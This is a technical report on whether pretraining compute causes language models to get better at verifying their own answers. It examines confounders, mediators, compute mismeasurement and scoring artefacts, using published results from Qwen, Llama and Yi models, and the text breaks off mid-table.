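# Does pretraining compute make language models better at checking their own answers? The confounds

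## The claim, the measurements and what counts as a confound

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers train it on an enormous body of text, adjusting its parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) until it predicts that text well. The trained model can act as a generator, which produces an answer to a question, or as a verifier, which judges whether an answer is correct and gives either a plain verdict or a score. In self-verification, a model judges its own answer.

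If a model can check its own answers, developers can have it attempt a question many times and keep only the attempts it accepts, or let an application hold back answers in which the model has low confidence. They can also train the model further on the answers it accepts, a loop researchers call self-improvement. None of these uses works if the model is as likely to accept a wrong answer as a right one.

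Larger models are often better at checking their own answers, and the usual explanation is pretraining compute, the number of arithmetic operations in the first and longest stage of training. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that one measure of self-verification rose roughly in line with the logarithm of pretraining compute. The paper describes its scaling analysis as "primarily observational", so the finding does not by itself establish that compute caused the rise. Models with more compute also tend to have different training data and different later training, and either could explain the improvement.

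### The causal claim and its weaker cousin

The causal claim is that raising a model's pretraining compute, with all else fixed, makes it better at judging its own answers. The weaker claim is that, among the models developers have released, those with more compute tend to judge their own answers better. The weaker claim could be true and the causal claim false if, for example, the companies with the largest budgets also put the most worked examples of error-checking into their training text. Their models would then have the most pretraining compute and be the best at checking, even if the extra compute contributed nothing.

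König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, give a definition that makes the causal claim precise. Let ψ stand for a training recipe, meaning everything a developer controls: architecture, data, optimiser settings, random seeds. Let *a* be a change to that recipe and *y* an outcome. The effect of the change is

τ(a, y; ψ) = E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(∅) | ψ],

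the expected outcome with the change minus the expected outcome without it. Here *a* might be a tenfold increase in pretraining compute and *y* a self-verification score. The expectations are there because two runs of one recipe differ by chance, so a single pair of models is thin evidence. And because ψ appears in the formula, the effect belongs to a recipe. Extra compute might help a great deal when the text is full of corrected mathematics and very little when it isn't.

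"All else fixed" needs careful definition because a developer can't change compute alone. Raising it means adding parameters, training on more tokens, or both, and then settings such as the learning rate have to change too. The rule for changing them, which König and colleagues call a scaling recipe, can stay fixed, as can the data mix and everything that happens after pretraining.

The ideal experiment would train many models with and without the extra compute and compare the averages, but nobody can afford to do this with the largest models. Researchers therefore either run controlled experiments on small models, which may not carry over to large ones, or compare models that others have already released, whose developers chose the compute and everything else together. Even the weaker claim is somewhat disputed. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared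 37 models on nine benchmarks, and its results suggest that models become less useful as checkers of their own work as they get stronger. The disagreement is partly due to differences in what each group measured.

### The training pipeline and the compute formula

Training happens in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a very large and mostly general body of text. Mid-training is a late part of pretraining in which the developer switches to a smaller, selected mix of text, often richer in mathematics, code or question-and-answer material. The result is a base model. Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions, suit people's preferences or reason at length. It uses supervised fine-tuning (imitating example answers) and reinforcement learning (rewarding good ones). Base and post-trained versions of one model can behave so differently that Lu and colleagues count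 them as separate families. Song and colleagues ran their main experiments only on base models to keep post-training out of the comparison.

The standard estimate of pretraining compute is

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six has a simple origin. To process one token, the network performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much again, so four more. Take a model with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens:

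6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²² operations (FLOP).

By this formula, training a 70-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens takes 8.4 × 10²³ floating-point operations, and so does training a 7-billion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens. A study that plots scores against C alone therefore cannot separate the effect of model size from the effect of the amount of training text.

The formula also doesn't account for what the tokens contain. A page of spam and a page of carefully corrected algebra take the same compute to process, so a developer can overhaul the mid-training data without changing C. The estimate excludes post-training and any compute that went into a second model whose outputs served as training material.

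### Four ways to score a verifier

Suppose a model answers a batch of questions, gets a share *p* of them right, and then accepts or rejects each answer. Let *t* be the share of correct answers it accepts, and *f* the share of wrong answers it accepts. (Lu and colleagues use the standard names, true and false positive rate.) The model checks its answers well if *t* is much higher than *f*. A model that accepts everything has *t* = *f* = 1, so its verdicts are worthless even though *t* is as high as it can be.

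If a developer keeps only the accepted answers, the share of those that are correct is

p·t / (p·t + (1 − p)·f).

Lu and colleagues define verifier gain as this share minus *p*, which is the improvement a developer would get by drawing new answers until the model accepts one. With t = 0.8 and f = 0.4, a model that is right half the time goes from 50% to 66.7%, a gain of 16.7 points. With the same acceptance rates, a model that is right 90% of the time goes from 90% to 94.7%, a gain of 4.7 points. The second model judges answers just as well but has less room to improve.

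Verifier gain is a special case of what Song and colleagues call the generation-verification gap. For a generator G and a verifier V,

gap(G, V) = J(G reweighted by V) − J(G),

where J is the expected score of the answers, which is simply accuracy when each answer counts 1 or 0. In self-verification G and V are the same model. Song and colleagues saw the problem of room: a generator with 99% accuracy can gain at most 0.01, and its few remaining errors are probably subtle ones. They therefore added a relative gap. Write A(x) for accuracy on prompt x before filtering and A′(x) for accuracy after it. Then

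relative gap = average over x of [A′(x) − A(x)] / [1 − A(x)].

The division is done for each prompt before averaging, so the absolute and relative gaps can have opposite signs. Suppose filtering raises accuracy from 50% to 60% on one prompt and lowers it from 90% to 85% on another. The absolute gap averages +2.5 points, but the relative gap averages +20% and −50%, which gives −15%. The signs also differed in Song and colleagues' data for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen-1.5 model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. With one scoring threshold, its absolute gap was +0.70 points and its relative gap was −0.35%. Even after the division, the relative gap still depends on accuracy.

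Papers also define the "generation-verification gap" differently, so a result about one version may not hold for another. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025), the gap is how far the answers a verifier selects fall short of those a perfect selector would choose, so a smaller gap is better. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) counts the gap as positive when accuracy with verification exceeds the accuracy of a single generation. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) subtracts accuracy at answering from accuracy at verifying, and separates gaps on facts from gaps on computation and on matters of taste.

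Acceptance rates and gaps are calculated from verdicts, or from scores that a threshold has turned into verdicts. When a model gives each answer a graded confidence score, researchers can use the scores without a threshold to measure discrimination, which is how well they separate correct from wrong answers. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) explains AUROC as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Ties count as half. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the answers, so a model whose confidence is far too high on all of them can still have a high AUROC.

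AUROC can mislead in comparisons of compute because it can shift when a task becomes easier or harder for the model, even if the model is no better or worse at recognizing its own errors. This is largely not a problem for the experiments in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025), because accuracy stayed mostly stable across the conditions compared. However, models trained with very different amounts of compute rarely have similar accuracy.

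Calibration is a different property: among answers to which a model gives 70% confidence, about 70% should be correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the mismatch,

ECE = Σ (nᵦ / n) × |accuracyᵦ − confidenceᵦ|,

where nᵦ is the number of answers in bin b, out of n in all. Zero is perfect.

Good calibration does not imply good discrimination, or vice versa. Suppose a model gets seven of ten questions right and reports 70% confidence in every answer. All the answers fall in one bin, where accuracy matches confidence, so ECE is 0. But every right answer ties with every wrong one, so AUROC is 0.5. Any confidence threshold keeps all ten answers or none, so filtering cannot improve accuracy. Suppose a second model also gets seven right, but reports 60% confidence in each correct answer and 50% in each wrong one. Its ECE is high, at 0.7 × 0.4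 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.43, but its AUROC is 1, and a cut-off at 55% would remove every error. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, makes the same point with a model that reports 90% confidence on every question and is right 90% of the time.

A perfectly calibrated model can lack discrimination only if its confidence never varies, as with the uniform 70% in the example. If it used two different confidence levels, its more confident answers would be right more often, and its AUROC would be above 0.5. Real models are less extreme, but good calibration still doesn't guarantee good discrimination. *System Switch* (2026) tested fast decision models on 600 command questions, and the two best-calibrated models without task-specific training (ECE 0.10) ranked only in the middle by AUROC. Evidence that compute improves calibration therefore doesn't show that compute helps a model catch its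 mistakes.

### Four problems in one causal diagram

The claim can be drawn as a diagram with pretraining compute on the left and the model's judgement of its own answers on the right. The arrow from compute to judgement is the effect in question. The developer's recipe sits above them, and problem-solving ability sits between them. Nobody observes compute or judgement directly, so the diagram also has a record below each one. The record of compute is the figure a researcher writes down, and the record of judgement is the test score. Four different problems can arise in this setup, and they need different remedies.

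A confounder is a common cause of compute and judgement. The developer's recipe is the obvious candidate, because well-funded teams train longer and also improve judgement by selecting better data and doing more post-training. This produces a correlation between compute and judgement even if compute has no effect. König and colleagues single out calendar time as a source of confounding, because architectures and data have changed together and newer data mixes increasingly reflect benchmark tasks. Researchers can address confounding by holding the recipe fixed or adjusting for it, but they can adjust only for what the developer has disclosed. Davidson and colleagues note that even published training data is so large that estimating a model's exposure to a given fact is close to impossible. Comparing only models from one family removes some of the differences, but models with the same brand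 name can still have different recipes.

A mediator is a step through which compute affects how well a model checks its answers. More compute makes a model better at solving problems, and a model that can solve a problem is better able to notice a wrong solution. This path is part of the effect of compute, so a study measuring the total effect should not control for problem-solving ability.

The cause, pretraining compute, can also be mismeasured. In distillation, a small student model learns from the outputs of a larger teacher. Suppose the student has 1 billion parameters and trains on 1 trillion tokens, which the formula puts at 6 × 10²¹ FLOP. If the teacher has 400 billion parameters and trained on 15 trillion tokens, it used 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, six thousand times as much. A chart that places the student at 6 × 10²¹ leaves out the teacher's compute. How much of that compute should count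 toward the student is debatable, since one teacher can serve many students. But if the small models in a sample are mostly the distilled ones, leaving it all out makes them look unusually good for their compute and flattens the trend. *Methods in causal inference. Part 3* treats errors of this kind as part of the causal structure, because an error in one variable's record may depend on other variables, as the error in compute depends here on the training recipe.

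In a scoring artefact, compute changes the score without changing the judgement behind it. The epidemiological framework in *Assessing risk of bias* classes this as systematic measurement error, which can arise when the exposure influences how the outcome is measured. The arithmetic of the absolute gap can produce such an artefact, as the example of the model with 90% accuracy showed. Answer style can also produce one. Cacioli's automatic marker compared each answer with a list of accepted ones and often missed a right answer inside a longer sentence. A comparison with 1,200 human judgements showed that it had missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. After he corrected the marking, the Mistral model's accuracy rose by 13.3 points and its confidence dropped from most informative of the four models to third, although the models themselves had not changed. Under the original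 marking, a bigger or more heavily trained model that happened to write shorter answers would also have gained measured accuracy.

### Why a mediator should stay in

When the question is the total effect of compute, comparing models of equal accuracy to isolate "pure" verification removes part of what the researcher set out to measure. Suppose ten times the compute raises AUROC by 0.06 through better problem solving and by 0.02 in other ways. The total effect is 0.08, but holding problem solving constant leaves only 0.02, and a reader would conclude that compute hardly matters.

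Adjusting for a mediator can bias an estimate away from zero as well as towards it. *Not always towards the null* (Smit, Boroumand and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a simulated study of education and breast cancer. Education raises the risk through some paths and lowers it through another, because educated women smoke less. The total effect is a risk difference of 0.02, but adjusting for smoking removes the protective path and the estimate rises to 0.13. The paper's rule is that adjustment shrinks the estimate when the mediated path and the remaining paths act in the same direction, and inflates or reverses it when they act in opposite directions.

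Compute may well affect self-verification through paths that work in opposite directions. As a model improves, it stops making crude mistakes, and the errors that remain are harder to spot. If that path lowered AUROC by 0.05 while all the others raised it by 0.07, the total effect would be an increase of 0.02, but a study that held the difficulty of the errors constant would report 0.07. To the extent that compute made the errors harder, their difficulty is part of compute's effect on self-verification rather than a confound to remove.

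Matching models on accuracy can also introduce a confound, because accuracy depends on data as well as compute, among other things. If a model trained with little compute is as accurate as one trained with much more, something else has made up the difference, and better data is a likely explanation. The low-compute model may also have learned to check answers from that data. The matched comparison is then between a model with more compute and a model with better data, even if compute and data quality were unrelated in the full sample.

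A fixed set of answers is still a valid test. Giving every model the same answers to judge shows whether more compute improves a model's ability to judge those answers, which for some uses is the more important question. It doesn't measure the total effect of compute on self-verification, because there a model trained with more compute has to catch the mistakes that it still makes.

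## Comparisons across released models

The cheapest way to study the effect of compute is to test models that are already released. Song and colleagues did this with base models from seven families: Qwen-1.5, Qwen-2 and Qwen-2.5 from Alibaba; Llama-2, Llama-3 and Llama-3.1 from Meta; and Yi-1.5 from 01.AI. Their results mostly support the weaker claim that models pretrained with more compute tend to check their own answers better, but leave open whether the extra compute is the cause.

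### How the relative gap changes with size

For each question, a model saw four worked examples and wrote 128 answers, sampled with enough randomness to differ. It then judged each answer once. The questions came from GSM8K (1,320 test questions) and MATH, a harder set (5,000 questions). Song and colleagues tried several ways of getting a judgement. In multiple-choice verification, the score is the probability that the model assigns to the word "Correct" rather than "Incorrect". In chain-of-thought verification, the model writes a short justification and ends with either a verdict or a score from 1 to 10. In a tournament, the model compares answers in pairs and the winners advance.

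With chain-of-thought scores, the relative gap rose with the logarithm of pretraining compute. Song and colleagues conjecture that the relationship is linear and expect its slope to differ between model families. They found no such trend in the absolute gap. The table gives their GSM8K results for the version that keeps answers scoring at least 8. Each cell lists values from the smallest model to the largest.

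| Family | Parameters (billions) | Accuracy (%) | Absolute gap (points) | Relative gap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5 | 0.5, 1.8, 4, 7, 14, 32, 72 | 11.3, 32.8, 50.2, 53.2, 63.9, 70.3, 74.6 | −0.01, 0.95, 2.14, 1.84, 1.69, 1.84, 2.47 | −0.13, 3.10, 6.92, 5.50, 8.00, 8.40, 14.96 |
| Qwen-2 | 0.5, 1.5, 7, 72 | 26.2, 48.8, 76.4, 81.7 | 0.64, 2.78, 1.97, 2.08 | 1.58, 9.96, 13.73, 14.34 |
| Llama-2 | 7, 13, 70 | 11.6, 21.6, 48.4 | 0.25, 0.97, 3.44 | 0.39, 1.79, 12.22 |
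| Llama-3 | 8, 70 | 45.7, 74.2 | 2.10, 2.59 | 6.16, 13.24 |
| Llama-3.1 | 8, 70 | 49.3, 71.7 | 2.09, 2.71 | 7.02, 12.65 |
| Yi-1.5 | 6, 9, 34 | 55.5, 61.0, 73.7 | 1.88, 3.61, 2.86 | 6.60, 14.29, 16.69 |

In these families, the relative gap rises in 14 of the 15 steps from one model size to the next. It falls only between the Qwen-1.5 models with 4 billion and 7 billion parameters. That drop is small with a threshold of 8, but with a threshold of 9 the relative gap falls from 8.12% to −0.35%.

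The trend is less consistent with other verification methods. The tournament's relative gap rises in only 10 of the 15 steps. With multiple choice, keeping the answers above each question's 80th percentile, the gap rises in 13. One of the two falls is from 15.84% for Qwen-1.5 7B to −15.54% for the 14B model. Song and colleagues therefore claim the scaling trend only for certain methods, and they report results at the thresholds that worked best on these same models. Both choices depend on results they had already seen, so the trend might well be less consistent in new models.

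Their statement that small models cannot self-improve also needs qualifying. They say the absolute gap is zero or negative under nearly every method for Qwen-1.5 0.5B, Qwen-2 0.5B and Llama-2 7B, but their GSM8K table supports this only for Qwen-1.5 0.5B. Qwen-2 0.5B has a positive gap in seven of the eight columns, and Llama-2 7B has no negative gaps, though many of these gaps are tiny.

Song and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these figures, but they report how much the absolute gap varies between questions, which allows a rough estimate of its uncertainty. The standard deviation is 5.3 points for Qwen-1.5 4B and 4.6 points for the 7B model. With 1,320 questions, the standard errors are about 0.15 and 0.13 points. The drop in the absolute gap from 2.14 to 1.84 is therefore about one and a half times the standard error of the difference, and could easily be chance.

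The relative gap is probably noisier, since it divides by the room left for improvement on each question. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 127 times out of 128. If it rejects only the wrong answer, the relative gap on that question is +100%. If it accepts 60 answers, including the wrong one, accuracy falls from 99.2% to 98.3% and the relative gap is −113%, so a single verdict can change the result by more than 200 percentage points. Strong models have more questions like this, so the figures at the top of the compute range may be the least certain. Song and colleagues still found the same trend when they repeated the Qwen-1.5 experiment at two other sampling temperatures, except for the 14B model at the higher temperature.

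The trend also depends on the task. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, filtering raised no model's accuracy by as much as one point, although the best model answered over 40% correctly. On 288 small Sudoku puzzles, only a few of the largest models gained noticeably. Qwen-2 72B solved 8.8% before filtering and 25.8% after. Song and colleagues suggest that most models' pretraining data included examples of checking mathematics but not Sudoku. If that is right, extra compute helps with the kinds of checking that the training text contains, and the slope on GSM8K partly reflects the training data.

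### Accuracy alone can raise the relative gap

The relative gap is meant to make strong and weak generators comparable, but it does not entirely succeed. Take one question on which the model has accuracy *p* and acceptance rates *t* (for correct answers) and *f* (for wrong ones). Subtracting *p* from the accuracy after filtering, p·t / (p·t + (1 − p)·f), and dividing by 1 − *p* gives

relative gap = p·(t − f) / (p·t + (1 − p)·f).

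The relative gap still depends on accuracy, *p*. With t = 0.8 and f = 0.7, it is 1.7% at 12% accuracy, 6.7% at 50% and 9.7% at 75%. A family of models with constant acceptance rates would therefore show a rising relative gap as the models got better at mathematics. This rise would be a scoring artefact, but it would look much like the published trend.

The odds of a correct answer are more informative here. From the same expression for filtered accuracy, which will be called p′,

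t / f = [p′ / (1 − p′)] / [p / (1 − p)].

So the ratio of acceptance rates equals the odds of being right after filtering divided by the odds before. A ratio of 1 means the verdicts carry no information. Calculating the ratio from GSM8K averages removes the direct dependence on accuracy, but the results are crude because they ignore differences between questions. For Llama-2, the ratio rises with model size from 1.02 to 1.06 to 1.15. For the seven Qwen-1.5 models, in order of size, it is 1.00, 1.04, 1.09, 1.08, 1.08, 1.09 and 1.14. Larger models still do better on the whole, so the trend is not purely an artefact. But the Qwen-1.5 models barely improve between 4 and 32 billion parameters.

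Song and colleagues' relative gaps for chain-of-thought and multiple-choice verification apparently come from different formulas, so their sizes are not directly comparable. They define the relative gap by dividing question by question before averaging, but their multiple-choice figures match a simpler calculation, which divides the average gap by the average room for improvement. For Qwen-1.5 7B with multiple choice at the 70th percentile, 7.18 / (100 − 53.17) is 15.3%, and the published relative gap is 15.34%. The same calculation for its chain-of-thought score gives 3.9%, but the published figure is 5.50%. The chain-of-thought trend also holds with the simpler calculation, which gives relative gaps of 0.3%, 1.2% and 6.7% for the Llama-2 models and still shows a rise in 14 of 15 steps across all six families.

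### Equal compute, unequal gaps

If compute largely determined self-verification, models with similar compute should have similar relative gaps. To test this, the next table compares two pairs of models from Song and colleagues' data. The compute figures are this report's own estimates from C ≈ 6 × N × D, where D is the training total usually quoted for each model: 2 trillion tokens for Llama-2, 15 trillion for Llama-3 and 7 trillion for Qwen-2.

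| Model | Tokens (trillions) | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Accuracy (%) | Relative gap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 70B | 2 | 8.4 × 10²³ | 48.4 | 12.22 |
| Llama-3 8B | 15 | 7.2 × 10²³ | 45.7 | 6.16 |
| Qwen-2 7B | 7 | 2.9 × 10²³ | 76.4 | 13.73 |
| Llama-3 70B | 15 | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 74.2 | 13.24 |

Llama-2 70B and Llama-3 8B were trained with nearly the same compute and have similar accuracy, yet the relative gap of Llama-2 70B is twice as large. Llama-2 70B has almost nine times as many parameters, while Llama-3 8B trained on more than seven times as many tokens, so perhaps parameters improve self-verification more than tokens do. But Meta also changed the training text between the two releases, so the difference could equally come from the data. The difference also depends on the verification method. The relative gaps are 13.77% and 8.51% when the models give a plain verdict after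 their reasoning, but 9.52% and 9.60% with multiple choice at the 80th percentile.

The comparison between Qwen-2 7B and Llama-3 70B is harder to explain with a single curve. Their relative gaps are almost equal, although Llama-3 70B had about 21 times the compute. Even if both models had trained on the same amount of text, Llama-3 70B would have had ten times the compute because it has ten times the parameters. The result doesn't depend on the chain-of-thought scores, since Qwen-2 7B is also ahead with multiple choice (19.74% against 16.13%) and in the tournament (17.17% against 11.28%). It is behind only when the models give a plain verdict (16.46% against 19.09%). Something about the Qwen-2 recipe apparently improved self-verification on GSM8K as much as a twentyfold increase in compute would.

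Accuracy doesn't determine the relative gap either, so that something isn't simply skill at grade-school mathematics, although both models get about three quarters of their answers right. Llama-2 70B, Llama-3.1 8B, Qwen-2 1.5B and Qwen-1.5 4B all have accuracies between 48% and 51%, but they differ considerably in how well they sort their own solutions, with relative gaps of 12.22%, 7.02%, 9.96% and 6.92% respectively.

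On Sudoku, Llama-3 70B and Llama-3.1 70B solved about the same share of puzzles, 1.63% and 1.68%. Filtering lowered Llama-3's score by 0.84 points and raised Llama-3.1's by 5.5. The exact numbers are unreliable because so few answers were correct, but the two models have the same number of parameters and similar quoted training totals, so compute is unlikely to explain why filtering affected them differently.

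These comparisons show that differences between recipes can be as large as the effect that a chart of relative gap against compute is meant to show. They don't rule out an effect of compute, since a higher-compute model from a better recipe might have done better still.

### The jump between two Yi models

Training recipes can differ within a family as well. From Yi-1.5 6B to Yi-1.5 9B, the relative gap more than doubles, from 6.60% to 14.29%, while the number of parameters increases by half. If the two models trained on the same number of tokens, the gap grows at a rate of 44 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute. From the 9B to the 34B model, the rate is only about 4 points. Unless self-verification happens to improve sharply between 6 and 9 billion parameters, something other than size must have changed.

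The training history of the previous generation suggests what it was. *Yi* (Young, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes how 01.AI built the original 9B model by duplicating 16 of the middle layers in the finished 32-layer 6B model, then training the enlarged model on about 800 billion more tokens. The team had recently collected and carefully selected around 70% of this text, and it added more code in the final stage. The 6B and 34B models had trained on one shared corpus of 3.1 trillion tokens, from which the team had deliberately left out large amounts of mathematics and code.

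The enlarged model was tested before it was trained further, so the scores separate the effect of the extra layers from that of the extra training. HumanEval and MBPP are programming tests.

| Original Yi model | GSM8K (%) | MATH (%) | HumanEval (%) | MBPP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6B | 32.5 | 4.6 | 15.9 | 26.3 |
| 9B, before further training | 31.3 | 4.1 | 12.8 | 25.8 |
| 9B, after further training | 52.3 | 15.9 | 39.0 | 54.4 |
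| 34B | 67.2 | 14.4 | 23.2 | 41.0 |

Adding layers did not improve the model by itself. After the further training, the 9B model beat the 34B model on MATH and on both programming tests, with about a quarter of the compute. *Dive Deeper into Yi-9B* also ranks it above Yi-34B for coding. Some of the improvement may come from training the new layers, but the 34B model had nearly four times as many parameters to train and scored lower, so the new text is the more likely cause. Young and colleagues mention extra code but not extra mathematics, although the MATH score more than tripled.

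It is less clear whether Yi-1.5 9B inherited this training. According to 01.AI's model card, *Yi 1.5 9B*, the company made the Yi-1.5 series by training Yi models on another 500 billion high-quality tokens, for a total of 3.6 trillion across the whole series. That total fits the 6B and 34B models (3.1 trillion plus 0.5 trillion), but a descendant of the original 9B model would have a total of 4.4 trillion, including the tokens used to train its 6B ancestor. Either the card leaves out the 800 billion or the new 9B model had a different starting point. If it did inherit the extra training, the jump in relative gap is at least partly an effect of data, even though the comparison appears to vary only model size.

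The 6B models show that a change of data can have a large effect with little extra compute. Yi-1.5 added roughly 16% to the training tokens of the 6B Yi model, and therefore to its compute. Young and colleagues measured 32.5% on GSM8K for the older model, and Song and colleagues measured 55.5% for the newer one. They used different prompts and sampling settings, so the 23-point difference isn't exact, and it concerns solving problems rather than checking answers. Still, 16% more of the same text is very unlikely to have produced a similar gain.

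### Omitted-variable bias

Statisticians call the underlying problem omitted-variable bias: a regression that leaves out a cause of the outcome credits that cause's influence to whatever variables it does include. Suppose that a model's verification score *v* depends on its compute and on the quality of its recipe *q*, which nobody has measured:

v = α + β·log C + γ·q + ε.

Here β is the effect of compute, γ is the effect of recipe quality and ε is noise unrelated to either. A researcher who has only *v* and *C* fits a straight line, and the slope of that line is the covariance of log C and *v* divided by the variance of log C. Substituting the equation for *v* gives

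slope = β + γ·δ, where δ = Cov(log C, q) / Var(log C).

The number δ is how much recipe quality typically rises with each unit of log C. The slope equals the effect of compute only if recipe quality doesn't matter (γ = 0) or has no linear relationship with compute in the sample (δ = 0).

Consider four invented models with 10²², 10²³, 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP, and let their recipe quality be 0, 1, 1 and 2. Suppose that a tenfold increase in compute truly adds 2 points to the relative gap and one unit of recipe quality adds 5, starting from 1 point. Then

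| log₁₀ C | Recipe quality | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 0 | 1 |
| 23 | 1 | 8 |
| 24 | 1 | 10 |
| 25 | 2 | 17 |

The fitted line rises by 5 points per tenfold increase in compute, two and a half times the true effect. The formula gives the same slope, since δ is 0.6 and 2 + 5 × 0.6 = 5. The line accounts for 96% of the variance (R² = 0.96). This close fit shows that compute predicts the score in this sample, but it doesn't rule out the bias, because the omitted variable moves with compute and so leaves little scatter around the line.

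If developers have lately put their best data into fairly small models, δ is negative and the slope instead understates the effect of compute. A comparison within model families suggests that something like this may have happened in Song and colleagues' sample.

### What comparing sizes within a family leaves out

A common remedy is to give each family its own starting level, known as a family fixed effect. Write *m* for a model and *f* for its family:

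v(m, f) = α(f) + β·log C(m, f) + γ·q(m, f) + ε(m, f).

Subtracting each family's average from its members' values removes α(f), and with it everything that raises or lowers the whole family equally. If all the members share one recipe, q is the same for each and drops out too. The remaining slope is the average relation between size and score within families, so Qwen-2's generally high gaps and Llama-2's low ones no longer affect it.

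For the 21 GSM8K models in the first table, this regression gives a rise of about 6.5 percentage points in the relative gap per tenfold increase in compute, with a standard error of about 0.9. The calculation is not in Song and colleagues' paper, and it assumes that all models in a family were trained on the same number of tokens. When each family is fitted separately, the slopes are 5.3 for Qwen-2, 6.0 for Qwen-1.5, 6.0 for Llama-3.1, 7.5 for Llama-3, 11.1 for Yi-1.5 and 12.3 for Llama-2. The positive association therefore remains after controlling for everything that models in a family share, which is evidence for an effect of compute.

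Ignoring family makes the association weaker. Qwen-1.5 is best left out of a comparison that needs absolute compute, because its token totals vary between sizes. For the other 14 models, using the token counts already given and 15 trillion for Llama-3.1, the slope is 4.5 points without family fixed effects and 6.9 with them. In this small sample, differences between families seem to hide part of the within-family trend. The main reason is that the Llama-3 models have small relative gaps for their compute.

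A family-specific level does not remove differences between members of the same family. If Yi-1.5 9B had better data than Yi-1.5 6B, that difference remains after subtracting the family average and still inflates the slope. Developers may also give their small models more tokens, or train them on the outputs of the large ones. The fixed-effects slope is still β + γ·δ, as in the earlier formula, but δ now describes how recipe quality varies with compute within families. Testing only base models, as Song and colleagues did, removes differences in post-training but none of the differences described here.

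Fixed effects also narrow the question. Members of a family usually differ much more in parameters than in tokens, so the within-family slope mostly reflects the benefit of a larger model and provides little evidence about training a model of the same size for longer. The comparison between Llama-2 70B and Llama-3 8B gives some reason to think that these two uses of compute are not equivalent, so a developer who applies the slope to any increase in compute could gain less than expected.

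A slope in log C describes a family well only if the relationship is a straight line. The Llama-2 curve steepens, with the relative gap rising by about 5 points per tenfold increase in C from 7B to 13B and 14 points from 13B to 70B. The Qwen-2 curve flattens, gaining nearly 4 points from 1.5B to 7B but only 0.6 from 7B to 72B, although the second increase in size is about one and a half times as large on a log scale. With two to seven models in a family and no confidence intervals, these differences in shape could be real, or they could be due to chance or small changes in the training recipe. Llama-3 and Llama-3.1 have only two models each, which is too few to show whether the relationship is a straight line.

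### Predicting from general ability

Song and colleagues call their analysis "primarily observational", citing a method for deriving scaling laws from models that other people have trained. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) collected results for 77 base models in 21 families on standard benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. A conventional scaling law comes from training one family at many sizes, which few researchers can afford. Released families typically contain only three to five sizes, too few for a reliable curve. Pooling families provides more models, but the families differ in how much ability they get from the same amount of compute.

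Ruan and colleagues deal with this in two steps. They first compress the benchmark scores into a few measures of ability with principal component analysis, a technique that finds the combinations of scores along which models differ most. One combination, roughly a weighted average of all the benchmarks, accounts for nearly 80% of the variation, and three account for about 97%. They then relate each model's ability S to its compute with

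S(m) ≈ θ(f)·log C(m) + ν(f).

The slope θ and the level ν both vary by family, so this equation is more flexible than ordinary fixed effects, which allow only the level to vary. Within families that have a controlled recipe, log compute accounts for more than 90% of the variance in the main ability measure. The last step uses S to predict performance on a more complex task, with the same coefficients for every family. The method therefore allows families to differ in how efficiently they turn compute into ability, but assumes that models with equal ability perform equally well on the complex task.

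The relative gap seems to follow compute less closely than general ability does. Straight lines fitted separately to each model family, with parameter count as a proxy for compute, explain 98% of the variance in Song and colleagues' GSM8K relative gaps for Llama-2, 89% for Qwen-1.5, 72% for Qwen-2 and 69% for Yi-1.5. The Llama-2 fit uses only three models. Noise must explain part of the weaker relationship, because a relative gap is a difference between two accuracies, while Ruan and colleagues' measure of general ability averages over many benchmarks.

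Ruan and colleagues wanted to predict performance, so they didn't need to know why one model family is more efficient than another, but the reason matters a great deal for the causal claim. θ and ν combine the effects of better data, a better architecture and exposure to benchmark tasks, so the equation measures differences between recipes without explaining them. Adding problem-solving ability to a regression on compute would make the causal estimate worse, because ability is a mediator of the effect in question and controlling for it would remove part of that effect.

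The method could still be useful for testing whether models with equal general ability check their answers equally well, whichever family they come from. The four models with about 50% accuracy on GSM8K suggest that such models may not, though accuracy on one benchmark is a much narrower measure than S. A proper test would need self-verification scores for many more models.

A comparison based on benchmark scores could also include closed models, whose developers publish neither parameter nor token counts. Ruan and colleagues could place GPT-4 on their ability scale from its benchmark scores, even though OpenAI had released no information about its training compute. A regression on compute can include a closed model only if someone outside the company first estimates its training compute, and any error in that estimate becomes an error in the explanatory variable. Song and colleagues' sample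 contains only open models released by 2024, the largest with about 72 billion parameters, so any claim about today's leading models extrapolates well beyond the data.

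## When each model grades its own answers

Self-verification scores would be hard to compare even if every model were trained with the same recipe, because each model judges its own answers. On GSM8K, about 88% of Llama-2 7B's answers are wrong, many of them probably in obvious ways. About 18% of Qwen-2 72B's answers are wrong, and those are errors that a much better problem solver still made. A stronger model therefore has fewer errors to catch, and they are often harder to catch.

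### Fewer errors can raise the score

As the previous section showed, the relative gap on one question depends on accuracy *p* as well as on the acceptance rates *t* and *f*:

relative gap = p·(t − f) / (p·t + (1 − p)·f).

The effect of accuracy can be large:

| Accuracy (p) | t | f | t − f | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 9.1% |
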